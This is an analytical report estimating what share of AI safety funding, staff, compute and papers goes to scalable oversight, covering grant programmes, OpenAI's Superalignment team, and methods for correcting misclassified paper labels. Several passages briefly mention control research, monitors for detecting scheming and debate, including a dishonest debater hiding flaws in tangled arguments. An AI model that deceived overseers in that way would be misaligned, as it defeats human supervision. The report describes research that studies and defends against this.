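Some of the "itemized" entries are broad totals. The $144 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund is the sum of six annual totals, each covering a year's grants to many recipients. The $159 million from the UK's AISI is mostly the £100 million budget of the government taskforce that preceded it.

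Trace, a database run by the funding platform Manifund, is much more detailed, with more than 4,500 grants worth $2.8 billion. But it does not solve the sorting problem, because Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that they may be inaccurate. Manifund also warns that some of the amounts are guesses.

In the genealogy, evaluations received about $96.7 million, or 13% of the total.

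| Source of evaluations money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Canada's AI Safety Institute (five-year budget) | $36.5 million |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute (four-year budget) | $19.7 million |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10.0 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10.0 million |
| EU AI Office | $9.8 million |
| AI Safety Fund | $9.2 million |
| Open Philanthropy | $1.5 million |

The four government bodies account for 79% of this funding. Their budgets can pay for more than evaluations, and the Canadian and Australian institutes also back the Alignment Project, a British programme that funds research on alignment and control. Some of the money in the table may therefore have gone to other agendas.

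The $1.5 million figure for Open Philanthropy, on the other hand, looks far too low. According to *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, the funder had made $28 million in technical safety grants in 2024 by the time of writing, with 68% of it (about $19 million) going to evaluations and benchmarks.

For oversight, the genealogy gives no dollar figure in its text and doesn't name the grants behind the total. Its finding that money for oversight ran ahead of papers rests on the measure

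gap = log₂ [papers on the agenda ÷ (average papers per dollar × dollars for the agenda)],

so an agenda with a negative gap has fewer papers than its funding would predict at the field's average rate.

Oversight can have a negative gap and still be poorly funded. Interpretability has 36.9 times as many papers as expected from its $1.04 million in grants. If that figure is based on the 1,223 interpretability preprints from 2020 to 2025 in the genealogy, the average agenda has about 32 papers per million dollars. An agenda with 100 papers would then have a negative gap if it received more than about $3.1 million, or 0.4% of all the grant money.

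The upper limit of $256 million is not much help either, because it also includes governance, control, robustness and several other agendas. It is what remains after removing field-building, evaluations, interpretability and $83.6 million with no specific safety agenda. The genealogy's underlying table is public and gives each entry an agenda, so readers can look up the amount for oversight there, but they would still need to check each label against what the grant paid for.

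### Why interpretability seems to have almost no money

Interpretability accounts for $1.04 million, or 0.14%, of the grant money in the genealogy, although it is the largest agenda in the conference data. This is mainly because companies pay for much of the research themselves, and lists of grants don't include the salaries they pay.

A rough calculation shows how much could be missing. Stephen McAleese counted 122 FTEs under interpretability. If each cost $300,000 a year, an invented figure, the total would be $36.6 million a year, 35 times what the genealogy records over its whole period. Even if he mislabeled half of them, the grants would cover only a small part of the cost.

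The genealogy's grant totals also leave out venture capital, which it counts separately because investors expect a return. Including the $50 million raised by the interpretability startup Goodfire would take the agenda's total from $1 million to $51 million. Leaving it out makes sense for a study of philanthropy, but research funded by investors is still research effort. Not all of the $50 million will pay for research, since a startup also has to build and sell products.

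The funding record for oversight has the same gap, because a grant database covers none of the company oversight teams that Arb Research lists. If 20 oversight researchers at large companies each cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $10 million a year, as much as the whole of OpenAI's best-known alignment grant programme.

The cost of a researcher also varies a lot between employers. One Alignment Project award fully supports five full-time researchers for two years, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). Awards in that round were at most £1 million, so each year of a researcher's time cost at most £100,000. If a company pays £500,000 for a year of a researcher's time, counting money would make its research look at least five times as large as the same amount of research time funded by the award.

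Even for one funder in one year, the total depends on the source. For Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants in 2024, the genealogy uses $28 million from the grants database but notes that the organization puts the total at about $50 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* gives about $12 million for "technical alignment and oversight", a narrower category. The $100,000 Michigan grant would be 0.2% of the largest figure and 0.8% of the smallest.

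### Programmes that asked for oversight research

Grant programmes go through several stages, and the figures for each are easy to mix up. A funder pledges a sum, invites proposals on certain topics, awards money to particular recipients, and pays them, often in instalments. The recipients then spend it. The FTX Future Fund pledged about $160 million at its launch in 2022. The genealogy traces $18.7 million in named AI safety grants before the fund collapsed that November, and the fund's total for AI safety was an estimated $32 million. Some recipients had to give money back.

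#### OpenAI's Superalignment grants

In December 2023, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million for research on aligning superhuman AI systems. Its topics included weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability and scalable oversight. Two of those three fall within the narrow definition of oversight, but the topic count doesn't measure their share of the money.

The forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* reports grants of $100,000 to $2 million for academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Because the grants vary so much in size, the number of awards is a poor guide to how the money is divided. If one $2 million grant went to oversight and 80 grants of $100,000 went to other topics, oversight would have 20% of the $10 million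 total but 1.2% of the awards.

A database could also easily count some of the programme's money twice. OpenAI ran the programme, but at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organization, according to the forum post. Adding a Schmidt contribution to OpenAI's $10 million would therefore inflate the total. So would counting the more than $2 million in prizes that OpenAI had planned, because it moved that money into the grants, according to a page for a talk by Collin Burns.

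OpenAI does not appear to have published a full list of awards or the total it paid. The $10 million shows that OpenAI wanted outside research on oversight, but without those records it is unclear how much of that research the programme funded.

#### Open Philanthropy's $40 million call

In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and more if it received enough good applications. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* projected that the funder's technical safety grants for all of 2024, excluding evaluations, would total $10.8 million.

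The call lists 21 research areas. Seven are about model transparency, which includes interpretability, and none of the 21 is titled "scalable oversight". Debate appears under "control evaluations", one of eight areas that Open Philanthropy was especially eager to fund. Another area covers AI systems that trick human raters into giving them high scores, a central problem for oversight.

Oversight's share of the listed areas is 0% if they are counted by title, or 10% if both of these areas qualify. Neither figure is a forecast of spending. The funder says its choice of areas is biased towards what its grant evaluators know, and it expected to fund some work outside the list.

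Grant size and type were just as open. Awards would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could fund anything from model access to general support for an existing institute or seed money for a new one. A $5 million grant to start an institute could exceed the combined funding of dozens of small projects, and the institute might later change its agenda.

Open Philanthropy pays successful applicants only after legal checks. News of awards has come out piecemeal. For example, Granted AI, a grant-search site, reposted a September 2025 university notice about two awards to the computer scientist Huan Sun. There seems to be no public tally of the awards by area, and the genealogy's itemized grants do not include the $40 million.

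#### The UK's Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is better documented. UK AISI launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropic funders. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two challenges: preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they may attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them. The first is close to control and the second covers most of the rest of alignment, so a count by challenge would not show how much work is on scalable oversight.

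The more detailed research agenda, *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, contains many questions about scalable oversight and debate, but it says this does not indicate priority. Some areas have more detail because AISI's teams and their collaborators had already worked on them, so counting the questions would probably overstate oversight's importance in the programme.

More than 800 applications came in. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60. It describes three of the projects, and the universities involved have described others. These are six of the 60:

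| Project | Closest agenda |
|---|---|
| "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them | Oversight or safety by design |
| Using the economics of incentives and information to align and control AI | Alignment theory and control |
| Making the outcome of AI training more predictable | Other alignment research |
| Models' ability to tell when they are being tested | Evaluations |
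| A mathematical model of how training produces misalignment | Alignment theory |
| What data agents need to reflect people's honest preferences | Oversight, broad definition |

Stanford MS&E's *MS&E Faculty Among AI Alignment Project Awardees* describes the last two projects. At most one of the six (17%) fits the narrow definition, and at most two (33%) fit the broad one. Six projects are too few to represent all 60, and AISI picked its three examples to show the programme's range. AISI has published the full list of awardees, so someone could classify every project. Calculating the share of the money would also require the size of each award, since awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

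The total awarded is not entirely clear. The announcement of the 60 projects describes £27 million as the funding available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI later reported on the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, that the programme had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects. Both can be true if the funders committed all the available money, which would make the average award about £450,000.

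Recipients will not have received all of that yet. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says AISI pays monthly in arrears, once a project has reported on its milestones, with rare exceptions. A two-year project that started in March 2026 would have received at most nine of its 24 payments by early December. Counting awards would put all of its money in the year of the announcement, even though most of it would be spent in 2027 and 2028.

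Some of the support may not be money. AISI's packages can combine cash, computing credits and help from expert researchers. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* likewise describes grants, access to computing and mentoring by AISI's scientists. If an AISI researcher spends a day a week on an oversight project, the size of the award might not reflect that work.

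#### The AI Safety Fund and the 2026 rounds

The AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the large AI developers. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients who have received more than $5 million. One funded project is "Scalable, Decentralized Oversight for Multi-Agent Networks". Apollo Research has a grant to build monitors that detect scheming, which fits the category of AI control.

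If that is the only oversight project, scalable oversight has 9% of the fund's awards. In the genealogy its share is zero, because the whole fund is filed under evaluations. That label is reasonable for the fund as a whole, since its calls were mainly about biosecurity, cybersecurity and evaluations of AI agents, but it leaves out an oversight project worth perhaps half a million dollars.

For 2026, funders have announced more calls for applications than awards. The Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to distribute $20 million to $40 million in the autumn, which the genealogy leaves out until the money is paid. AISI had said that the Alignment Project would reopen for applications in the summer, but its website now says that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, so any forecast that includes a second £27 million would need to be revised.

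Companies have also set up fellowships. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* describes a programme that runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and offers a monthly stipend, computing resources and mentoring. Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom* lists scalable oversight first among the research areas of Anthropic's 2026 fellowship, alongside control, interpretability and others, but the order doesn't show how many fellows choose each area.

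Granted AI also reports that more than 40% of Anthropic's first cohort later joined the company full-time. Anthropic then pays for their work through its payroll, which has no public description like the programme's. A researcher could therefore continue the same oversight project but no longer appear in a count of external funding.

### Computing power

Computing power needs to be counted separately because projects with the same number of people can use very different amounts of it. Weak-to-strong generalization experiments on large models can take a lot, while a mathematician can study the theory of debate with almost none.

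Suppose an oversight team and an interpretability team each have ten people and spend $3 million on salaries. The oversight team also spends $1 million on compute, and the interpretability team spends $9 million. Oversight then accounts for 50% of the people, 25% of the total spending and 10% of the compute.

Compute is also hard to price. A company that gives away credits with a list price of $100,000 may be giving up much less than that if the hardware would otherwise have been idle, or more if the hardware is scarce and could have trained a commercial model. To a researcher, the credits are worth what he or she would otherwise have had to pay for the compute, or nothing if they are never used.

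OpenAI made the largest known promise of compute for alignment. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team's work over the next four years. People often shorten this to "20% of OpenAI's compute", which would be a much bigger promise.

The difference comes from growth. Say that OpenAI had secured enough hardware by July 2023 for 100 units of compute a year, and that its capacity then doubled annually. Over four years it would have 100, 200, 400 and 800 units, or 1,500 in total. The pledge could then mean several things:

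- If the team got a fifth of the original hardware for all four years, it would have 20 units a year. The total of 80 units is 5.3% of OpenAI's compute.
- If it got a fifth of one year's use of that hardware, spread over four years, the total of 20 units is 1.3%.
- Only if the promise grew with the company would the team have 300 units, or 20%. The words "secured to date" in the pledge rule this out.

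The growth rate is invented, but any fast growth has the same effect. "Secured" may also have included hardware that OpenAI had ordered but not yet installed, which would make the starting amount larger.

These figures describe what OpenAI promised, but the share of spending depends on what the team received. OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, ten months into the four years. If OpenAI had delivered the compute steadily, the team would have received about 17 units by then, or 1.1% of the four-year total, on the most generous plausible reading of the promise. The team could have received much less if OpenAI planned to deliver most of the compute later. Other alignment teams may have received some of the compute after the closure. OpenAI has not published figures that would settle either point.

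Even a full record of deliveries would need two more numbers before it could show what OpenAI spent on oversight:

spending on oversight compute = compute delivered × cost per unit × fraction used for oversight.

The last of these is uncertain because the team did not work only on oversight. Its grant programme also covered interpretability, and its compute may have been split similarly. If the team received 17 units and used half for oversight, oversight would have had 8.5 units, compared with the 300 that "20% of OpenAI's compute" suggests. The genealogy treats the pledge as a promise with no figure and leaves it out of every total.

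## How definitions and sorting errors change the estimate

Two counts of similar papers can give different figures for oversight's share. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, November 2026) studies how little safety research deals with harm to Black communities, and includes another classification of conference papers. The classification covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, including ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Of the 2,182 it classes as safety research, 113 are about scalable oversight and 398 are about alignment training.

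The table puts these figures beside the earlier ones. A dash means that the published data give no usable share.

| Dataset | Total | Narrow share | Broad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from three AI companies, 2022–2024 | 80 papers | 1% to 39% | 39% |
| Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 papers | 7.0% | 26.7% |
| Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 papers | 5.2% | 23.4% |
| Shallow Review 2025, all listings | 772 listings | 3.2% | – |
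| Shallow Review 2025, four groups only | 432 listings | 5.8% | – |
| Preprints, 2025 | 3,813 papers | – | – |
| Staff, 2025 (narrow, without debate) | 604 FTEs | 0.5% to 5% | – |
| Staff, 2025 (including ordinary post-training) | 1,104 FTEs | – | at least 46% |
| Itemized grants | $763.6 million | at most 34% | – |

The definition of oversight affects the estimate far more than the choice between the two conference datasets. Counting alignment training as oversight adds 18 to 20 percentage points in each dataset, while the two datasets differ by less than four points under either definition. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share many papers and both projects used DeepSeek models, which may make the same mistakes.

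Readers can also get the wrong share by relying on a group's name. In Silva's table, the group "Scalable Oversight & Value Learning" has 6.0% of the safety papers, but 19 of its 132 papers are about multi-agent safety. Alignment training, which many people would call value learning, is in a different group.

The preprint row is blank because the 1,777 papers that matched the RLHF search include an unknown number from outside the 3,813. The broad definition multiplies oversight's share of papers by four, but it may barely change oversight's share of grant money. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records no itemized grants for reward modelling, the line of work that became RLHF.

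### Why the rows should not be averaged

The average of 7.0%, 5.2% and 5.8% is 6.0%, but this isn't oversight's share of any body of work. The conference datasets overlap, so the average counts some papers twice. It also gives 432 links from a curated list as much weight as 2,328 papers.

Weighting the rows by size doesn't solve the problem. Under the broad definition, the simple average for the company papers and the three conferences is 33%. Pooling them gives 652 of 2,408 papers, or 27%, because the conferences have 29 times as many papers as the companies. Some company papers also appeared at those conferences, so the pooled total counts them twice. Papers and staff can't be pooled because they are different units.

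Two percentages can also look similar only because their denominators differ. The Shallow Review's 5.8% is oversight's share of just four groups: oversight, control, interpretability and evaluations. The 7.0% from the three conferences is its share of all safety papers. If we limit the conference total to the same four groups and count red-teaming under evaluations, as the review does, oversight has 164 of 1,171 papers, or 14.0%, more than twice the review's figure.

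The estimate also depends on the definition of safety. Silva checked 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety research, and only 27% of them met Silva's definition. Silva classed most of the others as reliability research or general machine learning. If all the oversight papers were in that 27%, a share of 5.2% under Silva's definition would become 1.4% under Roytburg and Miller's.

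### Correcting for wrong labels

Even with a fixed definition, a classifier will label some papers wrongly. Two numbers describe how well it does:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of true oversight papers that the classifier labels as oversight.
- *Specificity* is the share of all other papers that it correctly leaves out of oversight.

The papers with an oversight label are a mixture of correct labels and false positives, so

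observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives

observed share = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity,

and rearranging gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains this formula as used in medical testing, where it dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to labels from language models.

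Suppose a classifier with 80% sensitivity labels 163 of 2,328 safety papers (7%) as oversight. The table shows the result for four invented levels of specificity.

| Specificity | True share | True oversight papers | False positives among the 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.8% | 204 | 0 |
| 98% | 6.4% | 149 | 44 |
| 95% | 2.7% | 62 | 113 |
| 93% | 0% | 0 | 163 |

Even with 95% specificity, more than two-thirds of a classifier's oversight labels would be wrong. Below 93%, the formula gives a negative share, which is impossible. Anyone who gets such a result has used the wrong value for specificity or measured it on papers unlike those in the dataset.

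False positives have such a large effect because oversight is a small category. More than nine in ten papers are about something else, and any of them could be wrongly counted as oversight. Missed papers matter less because there are few oversight papers to miss. With specificity at 98%, raising sensitivity from 60% to 100% lowers the corrected share from 8.6% to 5.1%. Lowering specificity from 98% to 95% has a slightly larger effect. For a category with an observed share of 40%, the same drop in specificity would only change the corrected share from 49% to 47%.

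The problem is worse for even smaller categories. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, warns that when only about one in a thousand cases is a true one, false positives outnumber true cases unless specificity is nearly perfect. The control category has nine of the 2,328 conference papers. A classifier with 99.5% specificity would be expected to label about 12 papers as control even if none were.

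It is hard to say which row of the table is closest to the truth, because neither conference project appears to have published sensitivity or specificity for oversight. If the classifier misclassified one in ten of the 457 alignment training papers as oversight and made no other false positives, its specificity would be about 98%. A specificity of 95% would require more than a hundred false positives, which seems pessimistic.

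The correction could also be close to zero. If the classifier mislabelled 15% of papers in every subdomain and spread them evenly over the other 16, its specificity for oversight would be about 99% and the corrected share would be 7.2%, almost the same as the observed share. Errors are unlikely to spread so evenly, though, because a paper on training with AI feedback is much easier to confuse with oversight than a paper on biological weapons.

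Measuring specificity precisely takes a lot of hand-checking. In a real example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test. After correction, the estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is larger than the estimate mainly because the specificity figure came from only 32 people without HIV.

Language models have the same problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could tell if pairs of points from different peer reviewers were similar. It correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs. If a classifier with the same error rates labeled 7% of papers as oversight, the corrected share would be 4.5%. One more false positive among the 94 dissimilar pairs would lower the corrected share to 3.3%, and one fewer would raise it to 5.7%.

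### How reliably language models sort papers

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) compared two language models with human coding of 536 papers. GPT-5.0 matched the human answer 84% of the time when a question had one correct option, and 66% when several could apply. Accuracy was below 60% on the question about a paper's main disciplines, which is probably the one most like sorting safety papers by agenda. Newer models may well do better.

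Silva's checks are more directly relevant. A second model, from a different family, reclassified a sample of the papers. The two models agreed on 98% of decisions about whether a paper belonged in safety or ethics, and on the broad group of subdomains for 85% of papers. The 85% figure covers both ethics and safety papers, and nobody has published one for oversight alone.

Percent agreement can be misleading when a category is small. Suppose two people sort 1,000 papers and each labels 70 as oversight, but only 35 papers are on both lists. They also agree that 895 papers are not oversight, so they agree on 93% of the papers, even though each rejects half of the other's oversight papers.

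Researchers often use *Cohen's kappa* to correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Two people who each picked 70 papers at random would agree about 87% of the time, mostly on papers that neither picked. Kappa is therefore (0.93 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 0.46. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial.

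Silva found the same combination of high agreement and low kappa in the step after the first screening, when a model judged whether safety was at least a co-equal goal of each paper and dropped the paper if not. The two models agreed on 85% of these decisions, but kappa was only 0.46 because most papers passed. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement in a way that is more stable when one answer dominates, was 0.79.

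This step sets the denominator, and it reduced the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182. If it had kept them all, and none of the extra papers were about oversight, oversight's share would have been 3.6% instead of 5.2%. The correction formula can't fix errors in this step because it assumes the set of safety papers is right.

Agreement also doesn't prove that either model is correct. Both of Silva's models followed the same instructions, so a poor definition could cause the same errors in both. A human coder reviewed 131 labels on which the models disagreed and agreed with the study's own model on 96 (73%). Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so the 73% doesn't measure accuracy across the whole dataset.

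People who see a model's reasoning may also come to agree with it. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had GPT-6 Luna score how far safety and ethics papers engaged with the other field and combined its ideas with their own. They then scored 272 papers themselves. Kappa between their scores and the model's was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. Where scores differed, they read the model's explanation and changed their own score if they found the explanation justified, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. Some of those changes were probably corrections, but the later figures don't measure how well people and the model agree independently.

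Human labelers can also disagree, so even a corrected share depends on whose labels are treated as correct. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, applied the correction formula to a language model's labels. The model labeled 23.3% of posts educational, and the correction reduced this to 19.5%. Using only one annotator's labels as the standard gave 12.7%, and using only the other's gave 24.0%. Two safety researchers who define oversight differently could easily produce a similar gap.

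### One label or several

Some disagreements arise because a paper belongs in two categories. One example is the paper on prover-verifier games, which Delaney and colleagues put under human feedback. Delaney acknowledged that the best category may not be clear when a paper touches several areas.

Under the conference projects' categories, the paper could count as scalable oversight, because a weaker system checks a stronger one, or as alignment training, because the method changes how the strong model learns to write.

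| Method | Scalable oversight | Alignment training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, oversight | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One label, alignment training | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal fractions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Full credit for each | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Splitting a paper equally between two categories keeps its total at one and shows that the work serves two purposes. Counting it fully in both is useful for finding every paper relevant to oversight, but makes the shares add up to more than 100%. Under the broad definition, both categories count as oversight, so the paper should count once however a coder divides it.

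The choice of method hardly matters for one paper, but errors add up if coders always resolve doubtful cases in the same direction. Suppose that out of 100 papers, six are clearly about oversight and eight others combine oversight with control. Oversight's share is 6% if coders count the eight as control, 14% if they count them as oversight, and 10% if they divide them equally between the two.

An equal split is still an assumption, since a paper might spend nine pages on oversight and one on control, and a coder who read only the abstract could miss that. Asking for several labels may also make a language model less accurate, as the results for disease papers suggest. A second label is still worth recording because it shows how much of the share depends on borderline papers. Silva's classifier could record a secondary subdomain for each paper, so the full data could support a fractional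 count, although the published totals use only the primary subdomain.

### A better way to estimate the share

A better estimate would start with one fixed set of work and let readers check every label. The procedure below uses the three-conference dataset as an example.

1. Fix the population before counting anything. State which conferences, years and tracks it includes, what counts as safety research, and how to treat duplicates. Keep the full list of papers, including those that the first screening rejects.

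2. Write down the narrow and broad definitions, with rules for difficult cases. The CHAI taxonomy, *Technical AI Safety Research Taxonomy Attempt 2025* (2025), describes oversight as ensuring alignment when directly evaluating outputs is impossible or impractical. That is a good start, but coders also need to know what to do with prover-verifier games or the monitoring of written reasoning. Silva's main prompt runs to about 4,100 words and includes worked examples of such cases.

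3. Allow several labels for each paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh allowed up to three risk or mitigation categories and shuffled the order in which the annotator saw them, so that the first option on the list had no advantage. Store the labels separately from any fractions, so that other researchers can divide the credit differently.

4. Check a sample by hand. At least two people should label it without seeing the model's answer or each other's, and their original labels should stay on record after they discuss disagreements. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows why the sample must follow a known random design. A convenient sample may contain unusually easy or difficult items, so its error rates may not apply to the rest.

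5. Calculate a range for each proxy under each definition, including the uncertainty from the hand-checking. Publish separate figures for papers, staff and money.

In the fourth step, the checkers could read all 164 papers that the model labelled as oversight and a random 300 of the other 2,164, rather than all 2,328. Suppose 120 of the 164 labels are right, and the checkers find three oversight papers among the 300 that the model missed. Three in 300 is 1%, which suggests about 22 missed papers among the 2,164. The estimated total is then 142 oversight papers, or 6.1% of the 2,328.

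Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the missed papers. Three misses in 300 checked papers is consistent with a true rate of roughly 0.3% to 2.9%, so the model could have missed 7 to 63 papers. Oversight's share would then range from 5.5% to 7.9%. Checking more of the 2,164 papers would narrow this range. A very small sample would help little, because *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) warns that 48 checked items per group cannot support a precise corrected figure.

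That range covers only sampling error under one definition. If the two checkers disagree about borderline papers, the calculation should be repeated with each person's labels, and the published range should include both results. Staff figures and grant labels need similar checks. If nobody has checked one of these proxies, its entry should stay blank.

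## Whether the field moved away from oversight after 2024

The most visible sign of a move away from scalable oversight is the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist at the time. Its stated goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, an AI system that could help align more capable ones. People would need a way to supervise that system's research, so oversight was central to the plan. The team produced the first paper on weak-to-strong generalization and ran the $10 million grant programme.

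OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever left in May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation days later. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had never fulfilled its pledge of compute to the team. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* (2024) cited a *Wired* report that OpenAI's other research groups would absorb the work.

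OpenAI kept the 25 people, so the closure alone doesn't show how much oversight research stopped. Some of them had probably worked on other topics, since the team's grant programme also covered interpretability.

### Signs of a turn towards control and evaluations

The 2024 edition of the Shallow Review said that a turn "towards control instead of alignment", which its reviewers had first noticed in 2023, seemed to have continued. This is weak evidence about oversight. The Superalignment team was still new in 2023, so its closure can't have started the turn. The reviewers also used "control" loosely. Their section on controlling AI systems included ordinary training methods and reward learning, while scalable oversight had a separate section.

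A year later, Arb Research listed OpenAI's safety teams and noted "no named successor to Superalignment". It also found no public alignment agenda at the company, only one researcher's personal views. The 2026 genealogy of AI safety goes further and concludes from the closure that scalable oversight lost its main institutional backer.

Other agendas were growing. The genealogy records 24 new safety organizations in 2024, more than in any other year, and describes a wave of very small groups specializing in interpretability, AI security and the monitoring of written reasoning. It itemizes no grants for evaluations before 2024 and almost $97 million since, nearly all from 2024 and 2025.

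Control measures have moved from research into use. Geoffrey Irving, who co-authored the original debate paper and was until recently chief scientist of the UK's AISI, recalls in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that no developer had control measures in place when the institute began studying them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed some.

Control and evaluations gained people, money and users, but this doesn't show that oversight lost any, because a growing field can add to one agenda without taking from another.

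### Teams that kept working on oversight

Leike, one of the best-known oversight researchers, left OpenAI for Anthropic, where Arb Research's 2025 list names him as leader of the Scalable Alignment team. A tally of OpenAI's staff would therefore count his move as a loss, even though he continued this work at a competitor.

Google DeepMind's amplified oversight team was still active in mid-2026. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe its aim as enabling weak overseers to give strong AI systems good incentives during training, which is almost exactly the narrow definition. They report that most of the team's effort, especially recently, goes into debate experiments that it has not yet published. A count of papers would therefore miss most of the team's work.

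The team has published a partial answer to a known weakness of debate, the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into so many hard subquestions that the honest opponent knows there is a flaw but can't say where. In the team's version, called prover-estimator debate, the opponent assigns a probability to each claim instead of having to find the flaw. The dishonest debater must then say which probability is unreasonable, but it can't, because its own argument is too tangled for it to tell.

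In another study, the team looked at people checking facts in AI outputs. Showing them evidence found by an AI helped a lot, but adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and reduce their accuracy.

The UK government took up oversight research after OpenAI closed its team. UK AISI set up a group on safety cases in 2024 and later split it up because work on misuse, control and alignment required different methods. According to *UK AISI Alignment Team* (Hilton, 2025), the alignment group's initial focus was using scalable oversight to train honest AI systems, and the posts that follow are about debate. In its funding priorities, UK AISI lists scalable oversight first among three problems that alignment methods must solve together.

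Some of those researchers have since left. In 2026 Irving and two colleagues from the alignment group helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that also includes researchers from Timaeus, which studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. The first of its five listed research areas is scalable oversight, which would include work on debate and amplification.

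Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. If Resolution split the base equally among the five areas, oversight would get $21.6 million, more than twice the whole Superalignment grant programme. The equal split is only an illustration, since Resolution says it will start with a subset of the areas and its final choice depends on which research directors it hires.

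### The dispute over OpenAI's agenda

People already disagreed in 2024 about whether the Superalignment agenda was continuing inside OpenAI. That year's Shallow Review listed the agenda as active under the name "automated alignment research". A reader objected in the comments that the team had dissolved and its leaders had left, and said they had seen no new work from OpenAI on building an automated alignment researcher. One of the reviewers replied that the work was continuing under OpenAI's Alignment Science team, with some of the same people, and that the agenda was also active elsewhere in the field.

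Two years later, each of them looks partly right. OpenAI's job advert for a *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a team that trains models to understand what users want, check their own work and report their limitations honestly. This work could help with oversight, but it differs from the old agenda.

OpenAI has returned to the old goal, this time as a company-wide priority. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, lists building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" as part of the first of the company's three priorities. This is broader than the Superalignment team's goal because such a system would also do research that makes AI more capable. Counting all of that effort as oversight would therefore seriously overestimate the share of research devoted to it.

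OpenAI again has a team with "oversight" in its name. According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, the team studies how increasingly intelligent systems "can be supervised, constrained, and corrected" and builds systems that review code and monitor the actions of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. JobGrid's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) dates the vacancy to 11 May 2026, several months after Arb Research found no named successor. The team may be new, or it may be a renamed existing group. Its advert covers both oversight and control, so a count by team name would classify control work as oversight.

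### Fewer people and papers

The simplest explanation for a shift away from oversight would be that fewer people work on it and publish less about it. That probably happened at OpenAI in mid-2024, but the evidence suggests the opposite for the field as a whole, since AISI's alignment group and Resolution have both appeared since then and Google DeepMind kept its team. The total change can't be calculated because none of these organizations says how many people it has working on oversight.

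The conference data don't completely rule out a fall in the number of oversight papers. The three main conferences accepted 370 safety papers in 2024, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026, but the total for oversight, 164, is pooled across years. If 60 of those papers were from 2024, 55 from 2025, 45 from 2026 and the other four from earlier years, the number would have fallen in both 2025 and 2026.

But this would mean that oversight fell from 16% of safety papers in 2024 to 4.5% in 2026. A decline that steep seems unlikely in a period when several groups were starting oversight research. Any fall at all would require a 2024 share well above the 7% average. The classification project's website plots its subdomains by year, so this is one of the easier points to check.

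Fewer papers also wouldn't necessarily mean less work. For example, a Google DeepMind team has run debate experiments that it hasn't published. Its managers say most of its effort goes to this work, so the lack of papers probably doesn't reflect a loss of interest.

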